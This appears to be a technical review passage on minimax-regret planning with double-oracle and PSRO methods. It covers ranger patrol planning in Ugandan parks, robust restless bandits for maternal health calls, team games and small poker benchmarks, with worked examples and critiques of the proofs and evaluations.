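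Because a patrol also affects next month's poaching, the rangers have to plan a sequence of patrols. To test for this effect, Xu and colleagues analysed seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, including 138,000 GPS positions from ranger patrols. They estimated how the probability of finding illegal activity in a cell depends on current and past patrols there. Current effort had a positive coefficient, since rangers who search more find more. Past effort had a negative coefficient in all five versions of the analysis, from −0.042 to −0.306, and every estimate was statistically significant. One extra unit of past effort, on their normalised scale, therefore lowers the odds of a find by 4 to 26 per cent.

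Earlier studies had been inconclusive, and Xu and colleagues describe theirs as the first to find deterrence in real poaching data. However, their data include only the poaching that rangers detected. Rangers who remove snares leave fewer for the next patrol to find, which would also produce a negative coefficient. Snare removal is unlikely to explain much of the effect if rangers remove only about 10 per cent of snares, as an estimate cited in the paper suggests.

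The estimates for patrols in neighbouring cells are less encouraging, with a coefficient between 0.39 and 0.70, compared with about −0.1 for past effort in the cell itself. If these coefficients are causal, patrols push more poaching into nearby cells than they prevent. But rangers also patrol more where they expect poaching, so heavy patrols in neighbouring cells may just be a sign that the area is at high risk.

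### How the two oracles learn

MIRROR starts with a random setting of the attractiveness parameters and several simple patrol policies. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Solve the restricted game for a mixture σ of patrol policies and a mixture μ of parameter settings.
2. Train a patrol policy to get a high expected return against μ.
3. Train a parameter setting and a comparison policy together, to make the regret of σ as large as possible.
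4. Stop if neither reply improves on the equilibrium by more than ε. Otherwise, alter the new parameter setting slightly in several ways and train a patrol policy for each altered version.
5. Simulate the new combinations of policies and parameters, add them all to the restricted game and return to step 1.

The agent's oracle in step 2 maximizes ordinary return, because nature's mixture fixes the benchmark. It uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for actions that can take any value in a range, such as hours of patrol. One neural network outputs the patrol and another estimates its expected return.

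The rangers don't see which parameter setting nature has drawn, but they can learn about it from where wildlife disappears. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) point out in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* that such a hidden draw makes the oracle's problem partially observable unless the policy can use the complete history. MIRROR's patrol policies take only the previous patrol, the current wildlife and the date as input, so a policy with a longer memory might do better against μ than any the oracle can find.

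Nature's oracle in step 3 solves the harder problem. If it made every cell highly attractive, no patrol plan would do well, so regret would be low. To create high regret, it has to make the neglected cells attractive and the heavily patrolled ones unattractive. The resulting regret depends on how well a comparison policy could exploit the change.

Ideally, the oracle would train the best comparison policy after every small change to the parameters, but each change would then require a full training run. Xu and colleagues instead update only the comparison policy in some training episodes, only the parameters in others, and both in the rest. The policy's network also takes the parameters as input, so what it learns about one setting can carry over to the next.

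This saves a lot of computation, but the search can get stuck. The oracle changes the parameters in whichever direction currently raises regret, so it may settle on a setting that is worse for the rangers than nearby settings but far from the worst overall. It can also reject a damaging setting because the comparison policy hasn't yet learned to exploit it.

For step 1, Xu and colleagues use support enumeration, which tries different combinations of strategies that each player might mix. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the populations, so linear programming would be better for large restricted games.

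### Why MIRROR trains on altered parameters

Xu and colleagues noticed that the policy DDPG trained for one parameter setting was sometimes beaten in that setting by a policy it had trained for another. The agent's oracle was therefore sometimes failing to find a best response even when given the parameters. Step 4 addresses this by training policies for several similar settings and testing each policy in every setting.

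The extra policies also improve the benchmark for measuring regret. MIRROR can't compute the best achievable return in an environment, so it uses the highest return of any policy it has found. Suppose the true optimum in some environment is 10, the best policy found so far gets 8, and the current mixture gets 7. The mixture's measured regret is 1, although its true regret is 3. If a policy trained for a similar environment gets 9 in this one, the measured regret rises to 2.

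The existing payoffs in MIRROR's restricted game can therefore change. When a new policy outperforms all earlier ones in some environment, it raises the regret of every other policy there, whereas in ordinary double oracle a new policy only adds a row to the payoff table.

Xu and colleagues argue that the extra policies add little overhead because simulation is accurate, regret needs only a subtraction once the returns are known, and small games are easy to solve. But each altered setting also requires another training run. They also say that bad additions never take the algorithm further from a solution. This is true of the final equilibrium, which gives a useless policy no weight, but before then a larger population can temporarily make the mixture worse. In guess-the-string, for example, the evader's risk of being caught rose and fell from round to round. This matters for MIRROR because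 Xu and colleagues stop it after at most ten rounds.

### Tests in a simulated park

Xu and colleagues tested MIRROR in a simulator based on the Ugandan data, with 25 to 100 cells. They compared it with four other ways of planning patrols:

- The "middle" policy assumes that each unknown parameter is at the midpoint of its range.
- The random policy ignores the state of the park.
- "RARL maximin" uses robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a policy alongside an adversary that tries to lower its return.
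- "RARL regret" is a new variant in which the adversary tries to raise regret, using techniques from MIRROR's nature oracle.

The middle policy resembles the midpoint path in route choice, but it lacks that path's guarantee of at most twice the best fixed policy's regret. The proof of that guarantee requires an average of two environments to act like a single environment with average costs. Here, attractiveness affects wildlife through the logistic function and several months of growth, so averaging the parameters doesn't average the returns.

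In the default test, the park had 25 cells, a patrol budget of 5 and a planning horizon of five months. Each parameter had a range of width 3. Xu and colleagues varied these settings, the strength of deterrence and the initial distribution of wildlife one at a time. They estimated each return from 100 simulated episodes and averaged the results over 30 trials.

MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting. Its advantage was clearest when the horizon grew from five to eight and then ten months, because the regret of the other methods increased considerably while MIRROR's increased only slightly. Its advantage also persisted in larger parks, including some with 100 cells and therefore 100 unknown parameters.

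Longer horizons also took more computing time. The charts of run times on a four-core machine extend to 6 hours for larger parks and 15 hours for longer horizons. Xu and colleagues consider 5 to 15 hours acceptable because rangers typically plan patrols once a month.

The simulator makes deterrence much stronger than the data suggest. Its default value of β is −5, so a full patrol cuts the odds of a snare in that cell the next month by more than 99 per cent. The strongest estimate from Queen Elizabeth National Park was −0.306. The two values aren't directly comparable because they are based on different scales for effort, but even the weakest deterrence tested was −3. Planning ahead helps most when today's patrol strongly affects next month's poaching, so the tests probably overstate how much real rangers would gain from it.

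### Why measured regret can be too low

Xu and colleagues measured regret using the policies and parameter settings their algorithms had found. This can understate the true maximum, because the search may have missed the worst parameters or the best policy for the parameters it did find. Wang and colleagues make the same point about population methods in general. They divide exploitability into what the players could gain by switching to strategies already in the populations and what they could gain from strategies the algorithm has not found. The second part is never negative, so leaving it out can make a solution look better than it is, but never worse.

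A low benchmark affects all methods equally within one environment, so the difference between two methods there is still correct. But the environment with the highest regret may differ between methods, and then a low benchmark can reverse their ranking. In this example, the benchmark in environment 2 is too low by 2:

| Patrol plan | True regret, environment 1 | True regret, environment 2 | Measured regret, environment 1 | Measured regret, environment 2 |
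|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Plan B has the lower true maximum, 3 compared with 4, but plan A looks better by the measured figures because its measured maximum is 2 and plan B's is 3.

A more serious problem is that the comparison favours MIRROR by design. The baselines are part of MIRROR's starting population, and Xu and colleagues calculate every method's regret from the same table of policies and parameters. MIRROR outputs the mixture with the lowest maximum regret in its restricted game. If that game uses the same table as the scoring, no baseline can beat MIRROR, however badly its oracles perform. Simulation noise and strategies added after the game was last solved could allow exceptions, but MIRROR's first place is still weak evidence that its oracles work.

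The size of MIRROR's lead is more informative, although part of it may come from randomising, since MIRROR can mix policies and each baseline is a single policy. Adding the best mixture of the simple policies alone as a baseline would show how much the oracles contribute.

Regret is hard to compare directly across horizons because total wildlife can grow over time. A regret of 10 animals after ten months may be a smaller share of the population than a regret of 5 after five months. But every method was tested over the same horizons, so wildlife growth can't explain why the baselines' regret rose so much more than MIRROR's.

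A better test would use parameters and policies that weren't used in planning. Bighashdel and colleagues do something similar in games where they can't compute exact best responses. After training, they train three new opponents from different random starting points, with twice the usual number of episodes, and report how much the best of them gains. For patrols, this would mean running several new searches for damaging parameters, each with a newly trained comparison policy. The result would still be a lower bound on the true maximum regret, but it wouldn't depend on the strategies MIRROR found.

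### Checking the guarantee

Xu and colleagues prove that MIRROR stops after finitely many rounds and returns a patrol mixture whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. The proof has several gaps, some easy to repair.

One is the benchmark in their equation for the value of the game. They subtract the best return that a single policy could achieve against nature's whole mixture. As Savage showed, this benchmark doesn't change the agent's minimax problem, so the equation's value is correct. But the theorem also relies on a condition that uses the same benchmark at the equilibrium, where the agent is already playing a best response to nature's mixture, so its regret by that measure is always zero. The condition can therefore hold only if the minimax regret is no more than ε. In the first route example, 2.1 would have to be within ε of 0.

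The lemma about the two oracles uses the correct benchmark, the best return in each environment separately. When this benchmark is used throughout, the regret at an approximate equilibrium is within ε of the game's value for every continuous game.

However, this is the regret against nature's final mixture. The theorem is about the worst case, for which the general bound is 2ε. MIRROR relies on a convergence theorem by Adam and colleagues, who avoid the factor of 2 by requiring the sum of the two players' possible gains to be at most ε. MIRROR tests each player's gain separately.

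The stopping test, as printed, has another problem. It compares the new replies with the equilibrium from the previous round rather than the current one. For the agent, it compares returns, which also depend on how rich the environments are. It can therefore stop too early even with perfect oracles, as in this example:

| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 |
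|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 99 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

In an example without the altered parameters, the algorithm starts with policy A and environment 1. In round 1, the agent's oracle finds B, and nature's finds environment 2 with C as the comparison policy. In round 2, the agent mixes B and C equally, nature mixes the two environments equally, and the expected regret is 5. The agent's oracle then finds D, which would reduce the regret to 1. Against nature's mixture, D returns 54 and the agent's current mixture returns 50, so the agent could gain 4. But the printed test compares 54 with the return of 95 from round 1 and finds no gain. Nature can't raise the regret above 5 either, which was also the regret in round 1, so the algorithm stops. Comparing the replies with the current equilibrium fixes this, and the printed version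 may be an indexing error.

The proof that the game is continuous also needs an extra assumption. Xu and colleagues argue that the set of patrol policies is compact because the set of possible patrols is compact. But a policy has to specify a patrol for each of infinitely many possible wildlife distributions, and the theorem of Adam and colleagues applies to strategies described by a finite list of numbers. It is enough to restrict the policies to neural networks of a fixed size whose weights lie in a fixed range. Each policy is then a bounded list of numbers, and small changes in those numbers have a small effect on the expected return.

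None of these repairs deals with inexact oracles. The lemma is supposed to show that both oracles return best responses, but its proof shows only that they are trained on the right objective, not that training reaches the maximum. Xu and colleagues observed that policies were beaten in the environments they had trained for, which shows that training sometimes falls short of the maximum.

The oracles are approximate, so their shortfalls add to the error. If the agent's oracle falls short of the best return by at most ε₁, and the regret found by nature's oracle falls short of the true maximum by at most ε₂, then with a corrected stopping test the mixture's worst-case regret is within 2ε + ε₁ + ε₂ of the lowest achievable. A tiny ε doesn't help if the oracles are poor. Poor oracles even make the test easier to pass, because the test gives the same result whether no improvement exists or the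 oracle failed to find one.

For MIRROR, ε₁ and ε₂ are unknown. Bighashdel and colleagues' guarantee for their version of PSRO has the same difficulty. They assume that each oracle gets within a given distance of the best response, but acknowledge that limited training data may prevent this.

The cap of ten rounds is a separate limitation. The theorem applies only when the stopping test ends the run, so a run that reaches the cap has no guarantee, even with exact oracles. Such a run could still report the best bounds so far, as McMahan recommended, but with learned oracles these would be only estimates.

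### Allowing for sampling error

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) handles errors in predicted poaching more explicitly. Its patrol planner, DiffOracle, predicts poaching with a diffusion model, the type of neural network used in many image generators. Nature can choose any distribution of poaching that is close enough to the model's prediction. The planner seeks the mixture of patrols with the highest worst-case return, so its objective is maximin return rather than minimax regret.

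DiffOracle estimates expected returns from samples because it can't calculate them exactly. Its theorem requires the number of samples per round to grow slightly faster than the cube of the round number. The algorithm then stops after finitely many rounds, and with a chosen probability neither player can gain more than 4ε by changing strategy. The experiments, however, used 500 samples in every round and again capped the number of rounds. The guarantee also assumes that the rangers' oracle is exact. This assumption is more reasonable than in MIRROR, because DiffOracle plans a single month's patrol and the return is assumed to be a concave function of effort, so standard optimisation methods can find the best reply.

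The evaluation is also more independent of the planner. It uses poaching records from Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, from 2010 to 2021, and sets aside 31 test cases, each covering 20 neighbouring cells in one month. Regret is the best return the rangers could have had, given the recorded poaching, minus the expected return of the planned mixture. Across real and synthetic data and two patrol budgets, DiffOracle's average regret was 62 to 74 per cent lower than that of a planner that relied entirely on the prediction, and its worst regret in the test cases was 59 to 79 per cent lower.

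These results are for patrols planned one month at a time. DiffOracle uses last month's patrols to predict poaching, but it doesn't account for how this month's patrols will affect poaching next month. MIRROR does, so it has to use reinforcement learning to compute both its replies and its benchmark.

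## Later uses in resource allocation, team games and uncertain planning

In MIRROR, a single agent commits to a mixture of policies before it knows the environment, and nature is its only opponent. One line of later work divides a limited budget among many processes, another adds an opponent who sees nature's choice, and a third lets the agent pick a policy after the environment becomes known.

### Sharing scarce help among many processes

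ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to expecting and new mothers. *Robust Planning over Restless Groups* (Killian, Xu et al., 2023) reports that 38 per cent of mothers stop listening and that health workers can phone only a fraction of the 100,000 enrolled. Deciding whom to phone is a restless bandit problem. The planner has N processes, called arms, and each arm has a state that changes whether or not the planner acts on it. The total cost of the planner's actions in each round can't exceed a budget B. The return is the expected total reward from all arms, with later rewards discounted.

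*Restless and Uncertain* (Killian, Xu and colleagues, 2021) adds uncertainty about how the arms change. The planner knows only an interval for each uncertain parameter, such as the chance that a phone call gets a mother to start listening again, and nature chooses the value from that interval.

The problem is hard to scale because N arms with S states each have S^N joint states. Killian and colleagues found that MIRROR's learning method failed to find good policies for a problem with just five arms, two states per arm and enough budget to help three arms at a time.

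Their agent oracle therefore splits the problem up by charging a price λ for each unit of help. Once the price is fixed, the best action for an arm depends only on that arm's own state. The right price solves

min over λ of [ λB / (1 − β) + Σ over arms of max over a of Qₙ(sₙ, a, λ) ],

where β is the discount factor and Qₙ is the discounted reward from arm n, minus what it pays for help, if it starts in state sₙ with action a. The oracle trains one small network per arm and another that sets the price. If the arms together spend more than the budget during training, the price goes up, and if they spend less, it goes down. When the policy is in use, a separate step selects actions that fit the budget.

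In nature's oracle, Xu and colleagues alternated between training the environment and the comparison policy, but Killian and colleagues give each its own learner:

- Player A trains the comparison policy and receives the ordinary reward.
- Player B chooses the transition probabilities. It receives player A's reward minus the average reward of the agent's mixture under the same probabilities.

This makes the oracle a multi-agent learning problem, because each player's task keeps changing as the other learns. To stabilise training, each player has a critic, a network that estimates future reward and also takes the other player's actions as input. The critic can then distinguish changes in reward caused by its own player from those caused by the other.

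Player B's reward only approximates regret. Regret compares two complete trajectories, one for each policy, but the oracle simulates the agent's mixture one step at a time from states player A has reached, so it may miss harm that builds up over several steps.

### What planning for one best guess can cost

Killian and colleagues prove that a policy which maximises return for one assumed environment can have arbitrarily more regret than the minimax regret policy. Suppose there are two arms, A and B, both in a bad state, with one round to play and enough budget to help one of them. Help moves an arm to a good state, worth R, with an unknown probability between 0 and 1. A planner who assumes that help is more likely to work on A always helps A. If help never works on A and always works on B, the planner's regret is R. Helping each arm with probability one half limits expected regret to R/2,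 so the difference between the two policies is R/2, which grows without limit as R does.

But the ratio between them stays at 2. Always helping B also has a worst-case regret of R, so all of the gain in this example comes from randomising.

Their synthetic test shows how easily a planner's assumptions can change its priorities. The chance that an arm stays in its good state when helped lies between 0 and 1 for arms of type U, 0.05 and 0.90 for V, and 0.10 and 0.95 for W. A planner who assumes the lowest values gives priority to W, then V, then U. With the midpoints, the order is W, U, V, and with the highest values it is U, W, V. If the true values are 0 for U, 0.9 for V and 0.1 for W, the best order is V, W, U, the reverse of the order chosen with the highest values.

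Killian and colleagues compared their method with planners that used each of these assumptions, a policy trained on the midpoints, and a random policy. They ran the comparison on the synthetic test, a model of ARMMAN's calls, and an epidemic model in which each arm is a region. The new method had the lowest maximum regret in all three. Its regret was about 50 per cent lower than the other methods' in the synthetic test and about 50 per cent lower than the best of them in the ARMMAN model. When they varied the planning horizon from 10 to 100 rounds, the advantage reached about 60 per cent.

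The comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, its starting population includes the three simple planners, so, as with MIRROR, it can hardly do worse than them on its own table of regrets. Second, Killian and colleagues ran nature's oracle once more against each baseline and counted any worse environment it found, but they didn't do this for the new method's final mixture. The regret they report for that mixture is the value of the method's last restricted game.

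They also prove that the method reaches a minimax regret policy in finitely many rounds, under these conditions:

- Each arm has only two actions, help or no help.
- Both players have finitely many pure strategies. For nature, this means rounding its parameters to a grid.
- Both oracles return true best responses.

The last condition is hard to meet even with perfect training. In the proof, the agent chooses arms by the Whittle index, which means finding the penalty on helping an arm at which helping is worthwhile for exactly B arms. This rule is optimal only in the limit of many arms, under a further technical condition, and when the transition probabilities are known. Here the agent has to respond to a mixture of environments, so it doesn't know which transition probabilities apply.

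The theorem does not cover these experiments, because nature chose from continuous ranges, the agent used a simpler rule to select arms, and each run stopped after six rounds. The lower regret is therefore an empirical result for these three models. For larger programmes, *Robust Planning over Restless Groups* proves that, under a technical condition, planning for groups of arms gives the same minimax regret strategy as planning for individuals. On real ARMMAN data, its policies reduced minimax regret by up to 50 per cent.

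### Team games with an informed opponent

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies a version of capture the flag in which a Blue team has to find and capture a flag that a Red team defends. Red knows where the flag is, but Blue knows only the possible locations and a rough prior probability for each. Blue is the agent and the flag's location is the environment, but Red is a third player who can respond to where the flag is placed.

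The usual solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which Blue maximises its expected payoff under the prior and Red plays a best response for each location. Blue is vulnerable if the prior is wrong or Red can influence where the flag goes.

In a minimax-regret equilibrium, Red still plays a best response for each location, but Blue takes Red's strategy as fixed and minimises its largest regret over the locations. Blue's regret at a location is how much more payoff it could have expected against the same Red strategy if it had known the location.

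This isn't a two-player zero-sum game, because Red minimizes Blue's payoff while nature maximizes Blue's regret. Leaving a flag undefended can raise Blue's regret, since an informed Blue team would capture it easily, but doing so doesn't help Red. The linear program for a regret game therefore can't find the equilibrium. Aggarwal and How use an approximation to find a candidate, then measure how far it is from equilibrium.

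Ignoring the prior altogether can make Blue too cautious, so they also define a probabilistically robust version. It has a threshold δ, and any group of locations with a total prior probability of at most δ must keep a total of at most δ. Nature can otherwise distribute the probability as it likes. In their small example, Red has only one strategy and Blue has these regrets:

| Blue's policy | Location 1 (prior 0.25) | Location 2 (prior 0.70) | Location 3 (prior 0.05) |
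|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Under the prior, Blue plays policy 2. If nature can choose any location, Blue plays policies 1, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, even though policy 3 is good only at the rare location. With δ = 0.15, nature can give location 3 a probability of at most 0.15, and Blue plays policies 1 and 5 with probabilities 0.46 and 0.54. This mixture's worst expected regret within that limit is 0.64, compared with 1.03 for the more cautious three-policy mixture and 1.11 for policy 2.

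### A regret game inside each best response

In ordinary PSRO, Blue's oracle trains one policy against Red's current mixture under the prior. Here, Blue's best response is itself the solution of a regret game against nature, so Aggarwal and How run a second double oracle inside each round. With Red's mixture fixed, the inner loop repeats these steps:

1. Find the distribution of flag locations that causes Blue's current population the most regret, within the permitted limits.
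2. Train Blue to maximise its expected payoff, and so minimise its regret, against that distribution.
3. Add the new policy to the inner population and recalculate the regrets.

When the training budget runs out, the policies in Blue's final inner mixture join the main population. Red's oracle still maximises Red's payoff against Blue's mixture.

Aggarwal and How tested Blue's half of one such round on a map with three possible locations. They used three fixed Red strategies, taken from the ordinary, minimax-regret and probabilistically robust solutions of a starting game with seven scripted policies per team. The prior gave the left flag a probability of 0.10, and δ was 0.15. For each Red strategy, they trained Blue in four ways from the same initial network and repeated this with 24 random seeds.

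The table shows the difference in worst-case regret between the probabilistically robust method and each alternative. Negative values favour the robust method, and brackets mean that the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. A capture is worth 1 and a failure −1, so a difference of 0.2 equals 10 percentage points in the capture rate.

| Red's strategy | Compared with training on the prior | Compared with unrestricted minimax regret | Compared with maximin return |
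|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equilibrium | −0.183 | −0.628 | (+0.013) |
| Minimax regret | −0.146 | (−0.039) | (+0.033) |
| Probabilistically robust | −0.155 | −0.059 | (+0.005) |

Compared with training on the prior, the robust method also raised Blue's worst-case payoff by 0.16 to 0.21, with no clear effect on its average payoff. Part of the gain may come from randomising, since the robust method returns a mixture of policies and training on the prior returns a single policy. The unrestricted method did worst against the ordinary Red strategy. In one run that Aggarwal and How examined closely, it spent most of its training on the rare left flag.

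The maximin method, which had the same limits on nature, did about as well as the robust one. Aggarwal and How noticed that in one run both methods had trained heavily on the right flag, so they designed a second map on which the methods would differ. Its middle flag is hard to capture even when Blue knows where it is, and its right flag is easy. Nature put a probability of 0.85 on the easy flag when maximising regret, because Blue had the most to lose there by not knowing the flag's location, and 0.85 on the hard flag when minimising payoff. Against the ordinary Red strategy, the robust method's worst-case regret was now 0.065 lower than maximin's, but maximin had the higher worst-case payoff.

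Aggarwal and How prove that the full algorithm reaches an equilibrium after finitely many rounds if the strategy sets are finite, both oracles are exact, and each restricted game is solved exactly. Regret must also be measured against the best policy in the full game. The practical version measures it against the best policy found so far, so it can stop at the wrong mixture even with exact oracles.

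For example, suppose there are two locations and Red has one strategy. Blue's payoffs at the two locations are 4 and 0 for policy X, 0 and 4 for policy Y, and 6 and −8 for policy Z. If the population contains only X and Y, Blue mixes them equally and measures a regret of 2. But Z raises the true benchmark at the first location from 4 to 6, so the equal mixture's true worst-case regret is 4. Blue could reduce this to 3 by playing X three quarters of the time and Y otherwise. An exact oracle would return this better mixture, but the algorithm would stop and keep the equal mixture because the better one contains no new policies.

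The experiments cover only half a round with Red fixed, so they don't show whether this happens in practice. They are evidence that the new training step can lower worst-case regret on these maps, but not that the full algorithm finds an equilibrium.

### Choosing from a few prepared policies

A rescue team may have to prepare for several possible layouts of a disaster area. An inspection will reveal the layout before the mission starts, but the team can't train for a different plan in every case. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* turns this into a planning problem with the following order of moves:

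1. The agent prepares k policies.
2. Nature picks an environment from a finite list.
3. The agent learns which environment it is in and uses the best of its k policies there.

The agent wants the set of policies that achieves

min over π₁, …, πₖ of max over z of min over i of regret(πᵢ, z).

In the regret game, the agent instead draws a policy without knowing the environment, so its regret in each environment is the average of its policies' regrets rather than the smallest. For example, in the three-policy game from the explanation of double oracle, policy A has regrets of 0, 6 and 4 in the three environments, B has 6, 0 and 4, and C has 4, 4 and 0.

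| What the agent does | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Draws A, B or C in advance with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Prepares A and B, then chooses | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Prepares all three, then chooses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same policies available, choosing one after seeing the environment is never worse than drawing one at random beforehand, because the smallest regret can't exceed the average. But a mixture can use more than the k policies an agent can prepare. Here, every pair has a worst-case regret of 4, so an agent that can prepare only two policies does worse than one that draws from all three without seeing the environment. We therefore can't infer from the value of the regret game how well a small prepared set will do.

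The policies in the set must be deterministic and memoryless. A policy with memory could use its history to identify the environment and change its behaviour, so it would in effect be several policies. Requiring the policies to be deterministic mainly makes the search finite.

The paper's algorithm, KAPS, solves this NP-hard problem exactly with two nested branch and bound searches. The outer search divides the environments into k groups, and the inner search finds the best single policy for each group. To get a lower bound on a group's regret, the inner search lets each environment have its own best policy among those still under consideration, since requiring them to share one policy can't lower regret. The outer search uses the fact that adding an environment to a group never lowers its minimax regret, so if the regret for two environments is already too high, it can discard every grouping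 that puts them together.

With k = 1 and a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for a mixed-integer program. In the smaller disaster rescue problem, KAPS found the best single policy, which had a regret of 0.34, while the lowest regret from any other method was 0.49. On a machine maintenance problem with k = 2, KAPS found provably optimal pairs within about 100 seconds, even with about 500 states or 100 environments.

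Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most on all six types of problem. One problem was to cross a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with seven possible layouts of holes, where reaching the goal was worth 1. The best single policy had a regret of 1.00, while the best pair had none.

KAPS is guaranteed to find an optimal set if it runs to completion. If it stops early, its lower bound limits how far its answer can be from optimal. The large benefit of a second policy was observed on these benchmarks and doesn't hold in general. In the three-policy game above, adding a second policy doesn't reduce worst-case regret at all, but adding a third eliminates it.

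## Poker and matrix-game tests of faster variants

Researchers have tried to speed up double oracle by solving each restricted game only roughly, combining known strategies more flexibly, choosing new strategies more carefully and starting from a better population. They usually test these changes on small card games and tables of random payoffs, where a computer can calculate best responses and exploitability exactly. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a deck of three. Leduc poker has six cards and two rounds of betting, and in Goofspiel the players bid numbered cards for prizes.

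All of these tests use ordinary payoffs, such as chips won, rather than regret. Any of the methods could in principle solve a finite regret game, because it is also zero-sum. But nature's payoff in a regret game includes V(z), the best return achievable in the environment, and some methods are much more sensitive than others to errors in V(z).

### Fictitious play and multiplicative weights

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, the players repeat the game many times, and each chooses a best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. In a zero-sum game, these averages converge to an equilibrium, but not steadily. The two routes from the first example show this when the only environments are (5, 12) and (10, 7) and play starts with route 1 and (5, 12). After five rounds, the agent has taken route 1 four times and route 2 once. That mixture has a worst-case expected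 regret of 2.4, close to the game's value of 2.1. After two more rounds, both on route 2, the worst case rises to 3.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Dinh and colleagues give a rate of T^(−1/(n + m − 2)) for the error after T rounds, where the two players have n and m strategies. With ten strategies each, halving the error would take about 262,000 times as many rounds.

The multiplicative weights method changes a player's mixture gradually instead of jumping to a best reply. Each strategy s starts with the same weight, and after round t the player updates it to

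wₜ₊₁(s) = wₜ(s) × exp(−η Lₜ(s)),

where Lₜ(s) is the loss that s would have had against the opponent's mixture in that round, and η is a learning rate. The player then chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to its weight.

A player's online regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single strategy in hindsight. If losses lie between −1 and 1 and there are N strategies, multiplicative weights with a suitable η keeps online regret after T rounds to at most √(2T ln N). The average regret per round therefore approaches zero as T grows.

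Online regret is different from the regret of a policy in an environment, which compares the policy's return with the best return achievable there. In the equilibrium of the route game, the agent's expected regret is 2.1 in every round, but its online regret is zero because no single route would have done better against nature's mixture.

Low online regret for both players leads to low exploitability. Suppose the agent and nature play a regret game for T rounds, and the agent's expected regret averages x per round. Let ℓ be the lowest expected regret any policy has against nature's average mixture, and u the highest expected regret the agent's average mixture has in any environment.

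- The agent's average online regret is x − ℓ.
- Nature's average online regret is u − x.

The sum is u − ℓ, the exploitability of the two average mixtures.

Multiplicative weights works unchanged in a regret game, and the agent doesn't need to know the benchmark V(z). The benchmark adds the same amount to every policy's loss, so it multiplies all the agent's weights by the same factor and cancels out of the probabilities. But nature needs V(z) for every environment it considers.

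With a billion strategies, the bound guarantees an average online regret below 0.1 after about 4,100 rounds, but the player would have to update a billion weights in each round.

### Online Double Oracle

Dinh and colleagues' method, Online Double Oracle, applies multiplicative weights only to the strategies found so far. Each player starts with one strategy and repeats these steps:

1. Update the weights of the strategies in its population.
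2. Find a best response to the opponent's average play since the player's own population last changed.
3. If that response is new, add it and reset all the weights to be equal.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, exploitability after T rounds is at most

√(k₁ ln k₁ / 2T) + √(k₂ ln k₂ / 2T),

where k₁ and k₂ are the final sizes of the two populations. Most of the dependence on k comes from the resets, because each player may have to start learning again up to k times. If both populations end up with 100 strategies, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 92,000 rounds. The basic version calls both oracles in every round. That is affordable when a call is a shortest-path search, but not when it is a training run, as in the patrol problem.

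k can be nearly as large as the full number of strategies, as in the bigger-number game. But when Dinh and colleagues tested random matrices, k grew with the size of the game at first and then levelled off at a value that depended on the support of the equilibrium. They also prove that if a game has a unique equilibrium, both players mix the same number of strategies in it. In a regret game with a unique equilibrium and only ten environments, the agent therefore mixes at most ten policies at equilibrium, although the algorithm may add others as it runs.

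Online Double Oracle can also exploit a weak opponent, because its low online regret doesn't depend on how the opponent plays. This has no value in a minimax regret game, where nature is an imaginary opponent and the goal is to prepare for its best play.

Dinh and colleagues tested Online Double Oracle on 15 games, including abstract ones and versions of real games. It had lower exploitability than fictitious play, multiplicative weights and double oracle on almost all of them. However, they solved double oracle's restricted games by multiplicative weights and counted every step, and a linear program would have avoided most of those steps. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, they counted calls to the best-response oracle instead, and Online Double Oracle still did better than the versions of double oracle and PSRO they tested.

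### Giving a new strategy its past record

Online Double Oracle discards what it has learned whenever it adds a strategy. To fix this, Wang and colleagues propose Virtual Double Oracle, which keeps the old weights and gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start.

The opponent's average mixture is enough to compute that weight, without replaying past rounds. Expected payoff is linear in the opponent's mixture, so a strategy's total payoff over τ rounds is τ times its payoff against the average mixture. A strategy whose payoff against that average is g therefore gets a weight of exp(ητg).

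Suppose that a population has two strategies with weights 2 and 1, and a new strategy is added with a weight of 3, based on its record. The player now chooses the three with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the first two keep their ratio of 2:1. Online Double Oracle would give each strategy a probability of 1/3, losing the evidence that the first had done better than the second.

Adding a strategy increases the online regret bound through a term called the insertion cost. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight after the addition to the total weight before it, here ln(6/3), or about 0.69. If each player's insertion costs plus a small starting term total at most ck for some constant c, and η is set accordingly, exploitability within the final populations is at most 2√(2ck/T).

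This removes a factor of √ln k from Online Double Oracle's rate. The factor is only 2.2 with 130 strategies, roughly the number found in Leduc poker, and the constants in the two bounds also differ.

The theorem bounds what the players could gain by deviating to strategies already in the populations, but not what they could gain from strategies not yet found.

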